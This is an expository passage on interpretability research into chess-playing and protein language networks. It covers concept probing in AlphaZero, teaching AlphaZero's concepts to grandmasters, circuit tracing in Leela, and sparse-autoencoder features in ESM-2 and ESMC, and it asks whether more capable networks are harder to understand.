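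One result suggests the opposite trend. Stockfish has a term for material imbalance, which adjusts the value of the pieces depending on which ones appear together. After about 100,000 training steps, probes became worse at reading this term from the network's later layers. Earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games had suggested that it judges imbalances differently from Stockfish. The network could be starting to depart from human ideas, but this is only one concept, and the formula reflects the judgement of one program's designers.

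AlphaZero arrived at many of the same concepts as human chess players, but its play developed differently. Nearly all the earliest recorded human games open with the king's pawn, and players tried more alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero started with all first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its training runs also differed. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, two of four runs came to prefer the reply 3...a6, and the other two preferred the Berlin defence, which human players long thought slightly worse.

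All of this evidence is correlational. The probes may have found something that only tends to accompany the human concept, and the team did not test whether the network uses it. Probes for known concepts also can't detect unknown ones.

### Extracting concepts that human play lacks

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, the set that Ayonrinde and Jaburi write as $C_M \setminus C_H$. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they test one by teaching it to a person or another network and checking whether the learner can use it.

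They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The difference probably reflects something the program learned late in training.

For each position, they ran the search and compared the line of play it chose with a weaker line it had considered. They assumed that AlphaZero chose the better line because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the activations of one layer. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of the weaker one. The concept should be at least as strong in the chosen line at every step, so they solved

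$$\min \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

Minimising $\|\mathbf{v}\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, favours directions that use few activations. If the plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. A single pair of lines would leave many possible directions, so the method also uses weaker lines that branch off at later moves.

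To check the method, they applied it to concepts that people had already labelled. In the layer they relied on most, the inequality held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a type of piece, and for 76% when the concept came from Stockfish. Strengthening a concept's direction in the activations also made the network better at puzzles about that concept.

Most of the directions they found represented something known or applied to a single position, so they kept only those they could teach to another network, the student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student to copy AlphaZero's move probabilities on example positions for the concept and tested it on other examples. It learned the concept faster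 than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

They also filtered for novelty, using the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between top human players. In the layer they used, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. They kept a concept only if, for any number of main directions, they could rebuild its direction more accurately from those in AlphaZero's games than from the same number in human games. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

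The novelty filter represents human play by AlphaZero's activations on positions from human games, which don't show what the players knew. An idea that every grandmaster knows but that seldom comes up in their games could therefore pass as novel. The teachability filter keeps only the concepts that another network can learn from examples, so it doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

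### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

The four grandmasters who took part were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the others between 2700 and 2800. Each player first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

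Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages. The counts below follow from those percentages and the number of puzzles per phase.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. Pooling the puzzles and treating them as independent gives a $p$-value of about 0.04, but the puzzles share players and concepts, so the evidence is weaker than that.

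The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The student network improved on random positions after learning a particular concept, and the players may likewise have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the specific concepts. The second set of puzzles might also have been easier. Kramnik had worked on the earlier study of AlphaZero, so he was already familiar with its play. On the other hand, the scores may understate what the players learned, since they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

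In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. The grandmaster moved it there directly. The provoked pawn move weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Luring a pawn forward is a familiar idea, but its connection to the sacrifice may be new. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. Results were worse for another concept, which involves giving up material to gain space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one.

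Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in how it weighs and combines concepts. It gives less importance to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches readily between the two sides of the board. This supports a mild form of the view that capability makes a network harder to understand. AlphaZero's play contains ideas that the best players miss, and readers can't fully understand these ideas from a description in existing chess terms until they have studied examples. But at least some of the ideas build on concepts players already know, and grandmasters seem able to learn part of them from four examples each.

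### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Its newer networks are transformers that take the board as 64 tokens, one per square. The strongest of them play at grandmaster level without any search, which raises the question of whether they do some searching internally.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without considering future moves. Altering the activations on a square to which a piece would move later in the line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Cutting a single connection between two squares in one attention head also had an unusually large effect on the correct move. They conclude that some form of look-ahead is important in many tactically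 complex positions. They do not know the exact algorithm, and they tested only whether the network follows one line, not whether it compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. The extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

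Knowing that the network looks ahead isn't always enough to predict what it will play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the look-ahead analyses on puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked and then been overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

Any chess player understands look-ahead, so it would be a familiar part of an explanation even for a network that nobody could beat. Researchers still lack an account of how the layers carry it out, and the reason could as easily be weak tools as the network's strength.

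### Taking apart a whole chess transformer

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed every layer of a Leela network instead of looking for one mechanism. They trained a transcoder to replace each multi-layer perceptron and a similar model, Lorsa, to replace each attention layer. Lorsa's features show which other squares they draw on. Each of the 15 layers got 16,384 features of each kind, with at most 30 of each kind active on a square. At a minute each, one person would need about four working years to read all 490,000 or so features. The replacements explained more than 60% of the variance in every layer, so they missed up to 40% in the worst layers.

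Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored samples of the features and the network's neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistently each responded to the same kind of thing and how complex that thing was.

| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The Lorsa score may be too low, because the players did not see which squares each feature drew on. The low score for neurons is relevant to the breadth explanation because this network only plays chess, so narrow training evidently doesn't guarantee neurons that are easy to understand.

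The players' scores don't show whether a label is right, so the team also checked 21 features against explicit rules, such as "active on squares where the opponent threatens mate in one". Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule that are active.

| Feature's label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
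| Piece that an own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares that an opponent's rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Own rook or queen lost because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Starting square of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Precision was above 80% for 16 of the 21 features, but recall was below 50% for 10. A reader can use a label with high precision and low recall to tell what is true when the feature is active, but not to predict when it will be active. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides an idea such as a mating threat among several features, each covering some of the cases. If so, the labels are too coarse, and someone could refine them with more work. Or the features may pick out distinctions that players don't make, a possibility that tests against expert labels can't rule out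 on their own. The 21 features are also a very small, hand-picked sample.

### A checkmate that the network undervalued

Lin and colleagues traced how the network chose between moves in one position. White's queen can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 (Qxh7+), but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a pawn capture with check (fxg7+) and 26.1% to a different queen capture. Such misses are rare, since the network solved 99.6% of a large set of mate-in-one puzzles.

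To trace a move, the team removed each active feature in turn and recorded how the move's probability changed. They kept the 200 features with the most influence and linked two of them if removing the earlier one changed the later one enough. They then tested parts of the resulting explanation by intervening.

| Intervention | Probability of Qxh7+ |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three Lorsa features from passing information from White's bishop to h7 | 23.4% |
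| Push the same three features strongly in the opposite direction | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for "an opponent's rook defends this square" onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Take White's pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Switch off the feature that detects this pawn | 90.6% |

Any chess player can follow some of this. The queen is safe on h7 only because the bishop protects it, and the capture works because a black knight stands between Black's rook and the pawn. The network represents both facts, and changing them changes its choice in the expected direction.

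The effect of the pawn on g2 is stranger, because the pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate. The team's explanation is that the pawn protects White's queen, so the network treats White's position as secure and becomes less likely to attack. Switching off the pawn feature weakened a later feature, linked to queen exchanges and to whether the queen is protected, by 37%. But when they suppressed that later feature directly, the probability of Qxh7+ rose by only 3.62%, compared with about 60 points when they switched off the pawn feature. The team therefore found the cause of the mistake, but the intermediate step they identified accounts for little of the effect.

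Any club player would see the checkmate, so superhuman skill didn't make this part of the explanation hard. A network may be hard to understand where it makes mistakes that people don't, and a stronger network should make fewer of them.

The traces also show that explaining one move does little to explain another, which adds to the total work. Among the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's two top-ranked moves, about 13 were shared on average, an overlap of 7%. The team also found that language models still struggle to describe the features reliably, even when shown the board, so automation can't yet do much of the interpretation. Some features remain hard for people to interpret too. Lin and colleagues list possible reasons, including errors in their replacements and people's limited ability to grasp patterns that span the whole board, but can't yet say which matters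 most.

### The same weights at different ratings

Comparisons between weak and strong networks usually involve different weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) avoids this by studying Maia-3, a model that imitates human players and takes an Elo rating as an input. The same 23 million parameters imitate a beginner when the rating is 700 and a strong player when it is 2500.

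Litman took positions from human games in which a knight, bishop, rook or pawn could attack the enemy king and queen at once, a tactic called a fork. He removed each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn at 19 ratings and recorded how much the score of the forking move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes from removing the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the work is

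$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

He used only positions where the fork was the model's first choice at every rating, so that the move stayed the same. Each piece had between 238 and 368 such positions.

The average depth in the eight-layer model increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for the other pieces as the rating input went from 700 to 2500. It rose at all 18 steps for all four pieces, and shifts this large almost never appeared when Litman shuffled the ratings. He also showed that depth doesn't just follow the model's confidence. As the rating rose, the best alternative to the fork became less likely, but its depth still increased by 0.22 to 0.29 layers. A second method, which tracks how early the move's score approaches its final value, gave a similar result.

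Two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed more at higher ratings and accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at 2500. A head in layer 2 contributed roughly the same amount across ratings. The design is good for showing that skill can change where a computation happens without changing the weights, so a circuit found at one rating may be less important at another.

Litman's depth measurements are much weaker evidence about difficulty, because he didn't test how well people understood the heads. Deeper heads might be harder to read, but his examples are mixed. The layer 5 head follows the geometry of knight moves and seems clearer than the one in layer 2, while the layer 7 head is more diffuse. These readings come from a single position.

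The experiment also doesn't reach the level of play that the capability explanation is about, because Maia-3 learned to play like people, and turning up its rating makes it imitate better people. The depth shifted by similar amounts for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so puzzle difficulty didn't predict the size of the shift. The shift was largest at low ratings. About 63% of the change for knight forks happened between ratings of 700 and 1200, and the last step, from 2400 to 2500, added only 0.013 layers.

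### A small network that plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Researchers have studied a network of about 1.3 million parameters that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in search. It solves more puzzles when it gets extra computing steps before it moves, which suggests that it plans.

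Researchers have worked out much of how the network plans routes. Certain channels represent the direction in which the player or a box will move from each square, and changing the activations in these channels changes the route. Other parts of the network extend partial routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much as a standard search algorithm does. The strength of the activations helps determine which of several competing routes the network keeps. Unlike a textbook search, the network handles each box separately instead of representing the whole warehouse as one state.

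The published explanation covers the network's main planning mechanisms but not everything it does. People solve these puzzles too, so the network is not a test case for concepts beyond human knowledge. The explanation does show that researchers can describe some of the steps in look-ahead as well as detect it, at least in a network far smaller than Leela's.

### Does difficulty rise past human level?

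None of these experiments shows a sudden change when play passes human level, but they were not well suited to detecting one. McGrath and colleagues' estimated ratings compare versions of AlphaZero with each other, not with people. Their probes would also keep scoring well if the network learned new concepts on top of the old ones. The network could therefore have kept learning concepts that nobody has named during the flat part of their curves.

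An explanation has to make sense to a particular reader, so it might be better to compare a network's skill with that reader's than with the world champion's. By that standard, Leela was already superhuman for the players who rated its features, since it won all five of its games against the one rated above 2100. They still gave its transcoder features 4.15 out of 5 for consistency. This counts against the idea that a network's parts become unreadable as soon as it outplays the reader. However, the players only had to notice that a feature's examples looked alike, as in the tests with image models.

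Varied training data may also have kept these networks readable. Self-play and large collections of human games supply a huge range of positions, and the CoinRun experiments suggest that a network trained on varied examples of one game forms clearer features. More training on varied positions may therefore make a strong network easier to understand, while the knowledge it has that its readers lack may make it harder.

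A better test would be to train dictionaries of the same kind on many saved copies of one self-play network, whose strength without search ranges from beginner level to well above the best human players. Players of different strengths would then study examples of a feature and predict which squares it will be active on in a new position. If capability is the main cause of difficulty, weaker players' predictions should start to fail at an earlier copy than grandmasters' predictions do. If superposition or poor tools are the cause, players of every rating should find the same features difficult.

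## Protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model is a transformer that processes these chains as text, with one token per amino acid, and learns by filling in amino acids hidden during training.

Protein models are a useful test case because they learn from a single kind of data, sequences in an alphabet of about 20 letters, but the sequences come from every branch of life. They also vary in size, and researchers at Meta trained the best-studied family, ESM-2, with between 8 million and 15 billion parameters. Biologists understand proteins only partly, so a network could easily learn something about them that has no name.

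Protein data always has the same format, so in that sense it is as narrow as chess, but its content may be broad. Features that help a model with antibodies may be useless for an enzyme that copies DNA, so a protein model may need many rare features, as a broad model does. If so, according to the superposition account, its neurons should respond to more than one concept.

### Structure from stored patterns

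Protein language models learn a lot about protein shape, although most train only on sequences. Evolution leaves evidence of shape in those sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often causes trouble unless the other changes too. Over millions of years the two positions therefore tend to change together, and a biologist who compares many related sequences can infer that they touch. Statistical methods made this inference before neural networks did.

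In 2024, a team led by Zhidian Zhang found that protein language models rely on the same clue. They measured how a model's predictions at each position depend on the amino acids at every other position, and used the strongest dependencies to predict which positions touch. According to the summary in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025), the models mainly store and look up patterns of co-evolution and have not learned the basic physics of folding.

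If a protein model works by storing co-evolution patterns, it can do something no person can do while using only concepts people already have. Biologists understand co-evolution well, but nobody can remember the patterns of many thousands of protein families. The model would then be hard to understand mostly because of the total work involved, though some of the mechanism would still be unexplained. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, ask how a model recognises a stored pattern from a single sequence, and how many of its features are devoted to such patterns.

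The newest models may do more than retrieve. In May 2026, the nonprofit research organisation Biohub released ESMC, a family of models trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, and claimed that the models have internalised the rules of protein biology (Biohub, 2026). Biohub used ESMC with a structure predictor to design proteins that attach to five disease targets. In laboratory tests, 36–88% of the small designs worked, as did 15–29% of those based on antibodies. The successful designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, which Biohub takes as a sign that the model isn't retrieving known solutions. But a protein can be new as a whole and still consist of familiar short patterns, which the model could be retrieving.

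### Matching features to a curated database

Simon and Zou trained SAEs on every layer of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers of 320 dimensions. Each SAE had 10,240 features. To find out what the features meant, they compared them with 433 labels from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts label parts of proteins, such as the place where an enzyme binds a metal atom.

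A simple comparison would be unfair, because a label often covers hundreds of amino acids and a feature only a few of them. One feature was active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, a type of enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was only 0.011, because it missed nearly all the other labelled positions. Simon and Zou therefore measured precision for each amino acid, but recall for each labelled stretch (a domain), so that a feature gets credit for a domain if it is active anywhere in it. This raised the feature's recall to 1. They combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ into the usual score

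$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which rose from about 0.02 to 1 for this feature. A feature matched a label if its score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. This rule makes sense for finding domains, but it is generous. A person who knows only that the feature matches "tyrosine recombinase" can predict which proteins will activate it, but not which two positions.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, compared with at most 46 neurons. These counts overstate the difference, because the dictionary has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The shares that matched were about 25% of features and 14% of neurons. A better comparison is the number of different concepts matched, which was up to 143 for features and 15 for neurons.

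More candidates also make a chance match more likely, but a control suggests that this isn't the main reason. When Simon and Zou trained SAEs on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, no features matched a biological concept. Hundreds of features did respond to a single type of amino acid, just as the features Heap and colleagues found in random language models responded to single words. Expert labels distinguished the trained network from the random one, which the automated scores for text had not done.

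The poor result for neurons is consistent with the superposition account. The network was very small and trained on one kind of data, but as with the chess transformer, neither property was enough to make its neurons readable.

A feature can match a label that is too narrow for it. Three features with similar directions matched the label for the barrel-shaped part of a family of bacterial receptors. One scored 0.998 and responded to almost nothing else. The others scored 0.793 and 0.611 and also responded to barrel shapes in many other proteins. "Barrel" would describe these two better, but the scoring method assigns them the narrower label.

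Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot label. Simon and Zou found that a cluster of the unlabelled features still responded to a well-known class of enzymes, glycosyltransferases, which attach sugars to other molecules. They also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe features from 40 example proteins each. They tested each description by using it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature.

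### The same dictionary for a small and a large model

Parsan and colleagues used the same matching method to compare the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 model with one of 3 billion parameters, which is 375 times as large. For each model, they used a dictionary of 20,480 features, with 100 active for each amino acid. The table shows how many Swiss-Prot concepts had a matching feature with a standard type of SAE.

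| Type of concept | Concepts tested | Matched in the 8M model | Matched in the 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 72 | 195 |
| Regions | 55 | 13 | 20 |
| Short motifs | 37 | 3 | 5 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| All types, including some not shown | 476 | 95 | 233 |

In a second type of SAE, smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations on their own. This type matched 72 concepts in the small model and, like the first type, 233 in the large one. Nearly 90% of the improvement in the table comes from domains, the large building blocks that recur in many proteins. Both models did poorly on short motifs.

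Parsan and colleagues tested only two sizes and note that a wider range could show whether the scores eventually stop rising. They add that the results may depend on the SAEs' random starting weights and on the sample of proteins.

The settings may also have suited the small model badly. They allowed 100 active features in a layer, which is hardly sparse when the layer has only 320 dimensions. The large model's layers have 2,560. Simon and Zou used a dictionary with half as many features and matched up to 143 of 433 concepts in the same small model, or 33%, compared with 20% in the table. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the lists of concepts differ and the 33% comes from the best of six layers. Still, some of the gap between the small and large models could be due to the tool.

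Even if the whole gap is real, it doesn't show that larger models are easier to understand. A network can have a feature for a concept only if it has learned the concept. The 3-billion-parameter model had learned more biology and predicted more accurately which parts of a protein touch. The score measures how much known biology appears in the dictionary, so it rises when a model learns more, even if no feature becomes clearer.

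The score also doesn't count features that match no concept. Suppose a small model has 95 features that match concepts and 5 that nobody can name, while a large one has 233 that match and 5,000 that nobody can name. The large model would score higher but have far more unexplained features. In the actual experiment, the large model had at most 2,677 pairs of matching features and concepts, so no more than 13% of its features could have matched anything. The experiment did not measure how hard the rest are to understand.

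A better comparison would first train a probe for each concept to check whether each model represents it. Researchers could then measure, for each model, how many of the concepts it represents have a matching feature, as a share of the total it represents. If that share were higher in the large model, its features would be cleaner, and if the shares were equal, the large model would simply have learned more concepts. The unnamed features would need a separate test, in which biologists study examples of a feature and predict where it will be active in a new protein.

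The existing result counts against the strong claim that a network's features become unrecognisable as it grows. It also fits the rising part of Olah's curve, although size and capability grew together here.

### The features of ESMC

ESMC comes in three sizes, with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, an account of the preprint, Biohub's team trained SAEs on every layer of all three. They concentrated on layer 60 of the 80 layers in the largest model. There they used a dictionary of 16,384 features, with 64 active for each amino acid.

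Each of these features has a written description. Agents based on GPT-5 proposed a description, checked it against other proteins and revised it, as Yoo explains in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides on the preprint. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) counted 3,096 descriptions of structural motifs, 2,984 of sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 of catalytic functions.

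Fewer than 20% of ESM-2's features have labels and all of ESMC's have descriptions, but this is little evidence about whether ESMC is easier to understand. Swiss-Prot has no label for many things, while an agent can describe any feature, even a muddled one. To compare the models, researchers would have to apply the same test to both.

One of the model's features, number 6716, responds to the nucleophilic elbow, a sharp turn in the chain that holds the reactive part of some enzymes in position. Evolution produced this turn independently in many protein families. The feature was active on it in 75 of 99 relevant enzymes, which had 25 different overall shapes. It therefore follows a chemical function across unrelated families, which memorising each family wouldn't produce. It might still be detecting a short pattern of amino acids that these enzymes share. The elbow is also a textbook concept,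 so biologists learn nothing new from the feature.

Laboratory data are a better test of whether features capture something that matters to the protein. A linear model based on 108 ESMC features predicted how mutations change the activity of Src, an enzyme involved in cell growth, with a rank correlation of 0.74. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* describes a similar test that used no mutation data to train the features. When a mutation silenced a feature for a known concept at more positions, the protein lost more function in laboratory measurements.

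Hu and colleagues used the ESMC features to predict which of 161 types of reaction a microbial enzyme carries out. A simple classifier that received only a list of a protein's 64 most active features was right for 78.9% of 974 test enzymes, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard tool that looks up the most similar known protein. Adding the strength of each feature raised the classifier's score to 85.6%. For the 123 enzymes where BLASTp found no similar protein, the right answer was among the classifier's first five guesses 62.1% of the time. The features evidently contain information about function, and the most informative ones had sensible descriptions, but a classifier can use a feature that no person understands.

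Other evidence suggests that one short description per feature is often too simple. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* says only that training encourages each feature to be "approximately monosemantic", meaning it captures one concept. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, plotted the amino acids that most strongly activated 24 features from layer 60 of ESMC. Most plots had a dense centre with several arms whose annotations differed. For one feature, one domain of unknown function accounted for 30.1% of the annotated amino acids in one arm and 0.7% in the others. Liu, Lei and colleagues also report that SAE features in protein models often mix several concepts.

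Some familiar ideas may not correspond to a direction. The alpha helix, a spiral, is one of the most common shapes in proteins. A forum post, *Weird features in protein LLMs*, looked at long helices in an ESMC model and found activations that repeat every seven amino acids. This makes physical sense because a helix turns about once every 3.6 amino acids, so seven make almost exactly two turns. The post suggests that the model represents a helix by this repeating pattern rather than by a single feature. An SAE would then split this familiar idea into several puzzling features. The difficulty would come from the SAE, and it could occur in a network of any size or ability.

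ESMC also allows two good comparisons. The first is between its three sizes, using SAEs that one team trained in the same way. The second would hold size nearly fixed and vary the data. The 600-million-parameter ESMC model is about as large as the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, but it learned from about 56 times as many sequences, many of them from microbes in soil, oceans and animal guts. ESM-2's accuracy levelled off at larger sizes, which Yoo attributes to its smaller dataset, while ESMC's kept rising. If diverse examples make features clearer, as the CoinRun experiments suggest, the ESMC model should have clearer features than its ESM-2 counterpart, though it may also have learned more about proteins.

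### Describing features by their geometry

A feature without a database label may still respond to something people can describe, such as a tight bend in the protein chain. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested this on the smallest ESM-2 model, using dictionaries of 10,240 features per layer.

For each feature, the researchers collected proteins that activated it strongly and looked up the shapes AlphaFold had predicted for them. They summarised the window of 21 amino acids around each amino acid in 44 numbers describing its curvature, twist, contacts with other parts of the chain and rough chemical composition. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature would be active. Its score combines precision and recall into a value between 0 and 1. A feature is typically active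 on only about 1% of amino acids, so random guessing scores about 0.01.

To check whether a result was better than chance, they shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times and compared the scores.

| Layer | Features with a significant annotation of any kind | Features with a significant geometric annotation | Share of geometric annotations scoring above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.5% | 84.4% | 4.9% |
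| 4 | 93.5% | 92.8% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 94.6% | 94.5% | 8.1% |

Nearly every feature has some connection with local shape, but it is usually weak. In layer 4, the best of the three, only about 17% of features had a geometric annotation that scored above 0.3. Setlur and colleagues concentrate on these stronger cases. Even for these, the annotation is a classifier with 44 inputs, and a person has to work out which inputs matter before describing what the feature detects.

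The method is better at showing why database labels are too coarse. Four features in layer 4 all matched the label for one domain, found in enzymes that use the cell's fuel molecule, ATP, but in an example protein they were active on different parts of the domain. Two covered different sections of a group of helices, one covered the links between two groups, and one covered the next group along. From the database label alone, a person would think that the model has four copies of the same feature. Geometry could distinguish about 78% of the features in that layer that shared a label.

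Setlur and colleagues also tried the classifiers on proteins from microbes known only from DNA in environmental samples. In layer 6, 420 features had a typical score above 0.5 on these proteins, so their geometric descriptions held even where no database label was available. When the team removed geometrically annotated features from the model, its predictions of which parts of a protein touch often shifted in the expected direction, and by more than when they removed comparable control features. This suggests that the model uses at least some of these features.

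The analysis may be somewhat circular, as the paper acknowledges, because the protein shapes come from AlphaFold, another neural network. The paper includes a small check with shapes measured in the laboratory and similar results for an ESM-2 model with 35 million parameters. Neither model studied is large, so it is still unknown whether geometry would describe more or fewer of the features in a model with billions of parameters.

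### Networks that predict structure

ESM-2 models predict hidden amino acids, whereas structure predictors such as ESMFold predict the positions of atoms. ESMFold takes its input from the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model. Parsan and colleagues replaced that input with their SAE's reconstruction of a single layer and predicted the shapes of 17 test proteins. The average error was 3.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 3.1 for the unmodified system and 15.1 when they removed the language model's information. Keeping only 8 to 32 active features per amino acid was enough to recover the structures reasonably well.

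They also changed one feature that tracks how strongly amino acids repel water. In the muscle protein myoglobin, this increased the surface area exposed to water by 31.5% and left most of the predicted shape intact. This happened even when ESMFold received the correct sequence, so the feature directly affects the predicted structure. The team didn't study the part of ESMFold that turns this information into a shape, and they note that a simpler method might have had the same effect.

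Other predictors' design makes them harder to interpret. Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together, stores a list of numbers for each token and another for every pair of tokens. The number of pairs to explain grows with the square of the length, reaching 90,000 for a complex of 300 tokens. To handle this, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, compressed the pairs into a summary for each token and trained one set of features to reconstruct both the token and pair information.

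At the level of whole complexes, 53.2% of the tested concepts matched a feature in one Boltz-2 layer, while 19.7% matched a neuron in an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters. At the level of single tokens, the figures were 29.1% and 0.8%. But this compares features in one network with neurons in another, so it doesn't show that structure predictors are easier to understand than sequence models.

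Migliorini and colleagues then looked for features that help predict Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly small molecules bind. They needed 291 of the 16,384 features to explain about half of the variation in those estimates. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the small molecules, and the team couldn't say what these features represent, because hardly any annotations exist for the molecules. The immediate obstacle is the lack of labels, and a chemist who studied the examples might recognise some of the features. The result therefore doesn't clearly support the capability explanation, which predicts features that researchers can isolate but not name.

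*RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model taught to fold proteins, and helps clarify how much labeling depends on the list of concepts. Its developers trained SAEs on the part of the model that stores information about the fold, then compared the features with 9,276 Swiss-Prot concepts, almost 20 times as many as Parsan and colleagues used. Only 13.7% of the features received a label, against 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The two studies used different matching rules, but even the much longer list left most of the features unlabeled. The SAE also left 9% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

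*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly distinguishes how interpretable a feature is from how good its description is. A feature can be perfectly consistent and still have a bad description because the language model that wrote the description lacks the right knowledge. The paper proposes a test that needs neither an explanation nor a predefined label. Such tests are the most promising for proteins, where both explanations and labels depend on what biologists already know.

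### Has a feature led to a discovery?

If protein models contain concepts that biologists lack, studying their features should eventually produce discoveries that can be confirmed in the laboratory. Researchers have claimed several results that come close to such discoveries.

Many findings from protein models apply a known concept to a new protein. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, used ESM-2 features to find at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a database that classifies protein shapes. They also matched at least 8,077 unannotated microbial proteins to known ones. These results are useful to biologists and show that many gaps are in the databases rather than in human understanding, but they don't add any concepts.

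Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of proteins that may be unknown enzymes, none of which they have tested in the laboratory. They picked the candidates by searching existing annotations for words related to enzymes, not by reading the model's features.

Biohub has also used ESMC's features to build an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences, in which proteins with similar features lie close together. Biohub reports links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life. Scientific American describes one, a resemblance between CRISPR proteins, which bacteria use for defence, and a gene-editing protein that scientists had identified in a soil fungus in 2023. The atlas shows a real relationship, but biologists already knew about the protein. Biohub's laboratory successes were with designed proteins, which tested the model's predictions but not anyone's explanation of a feature.

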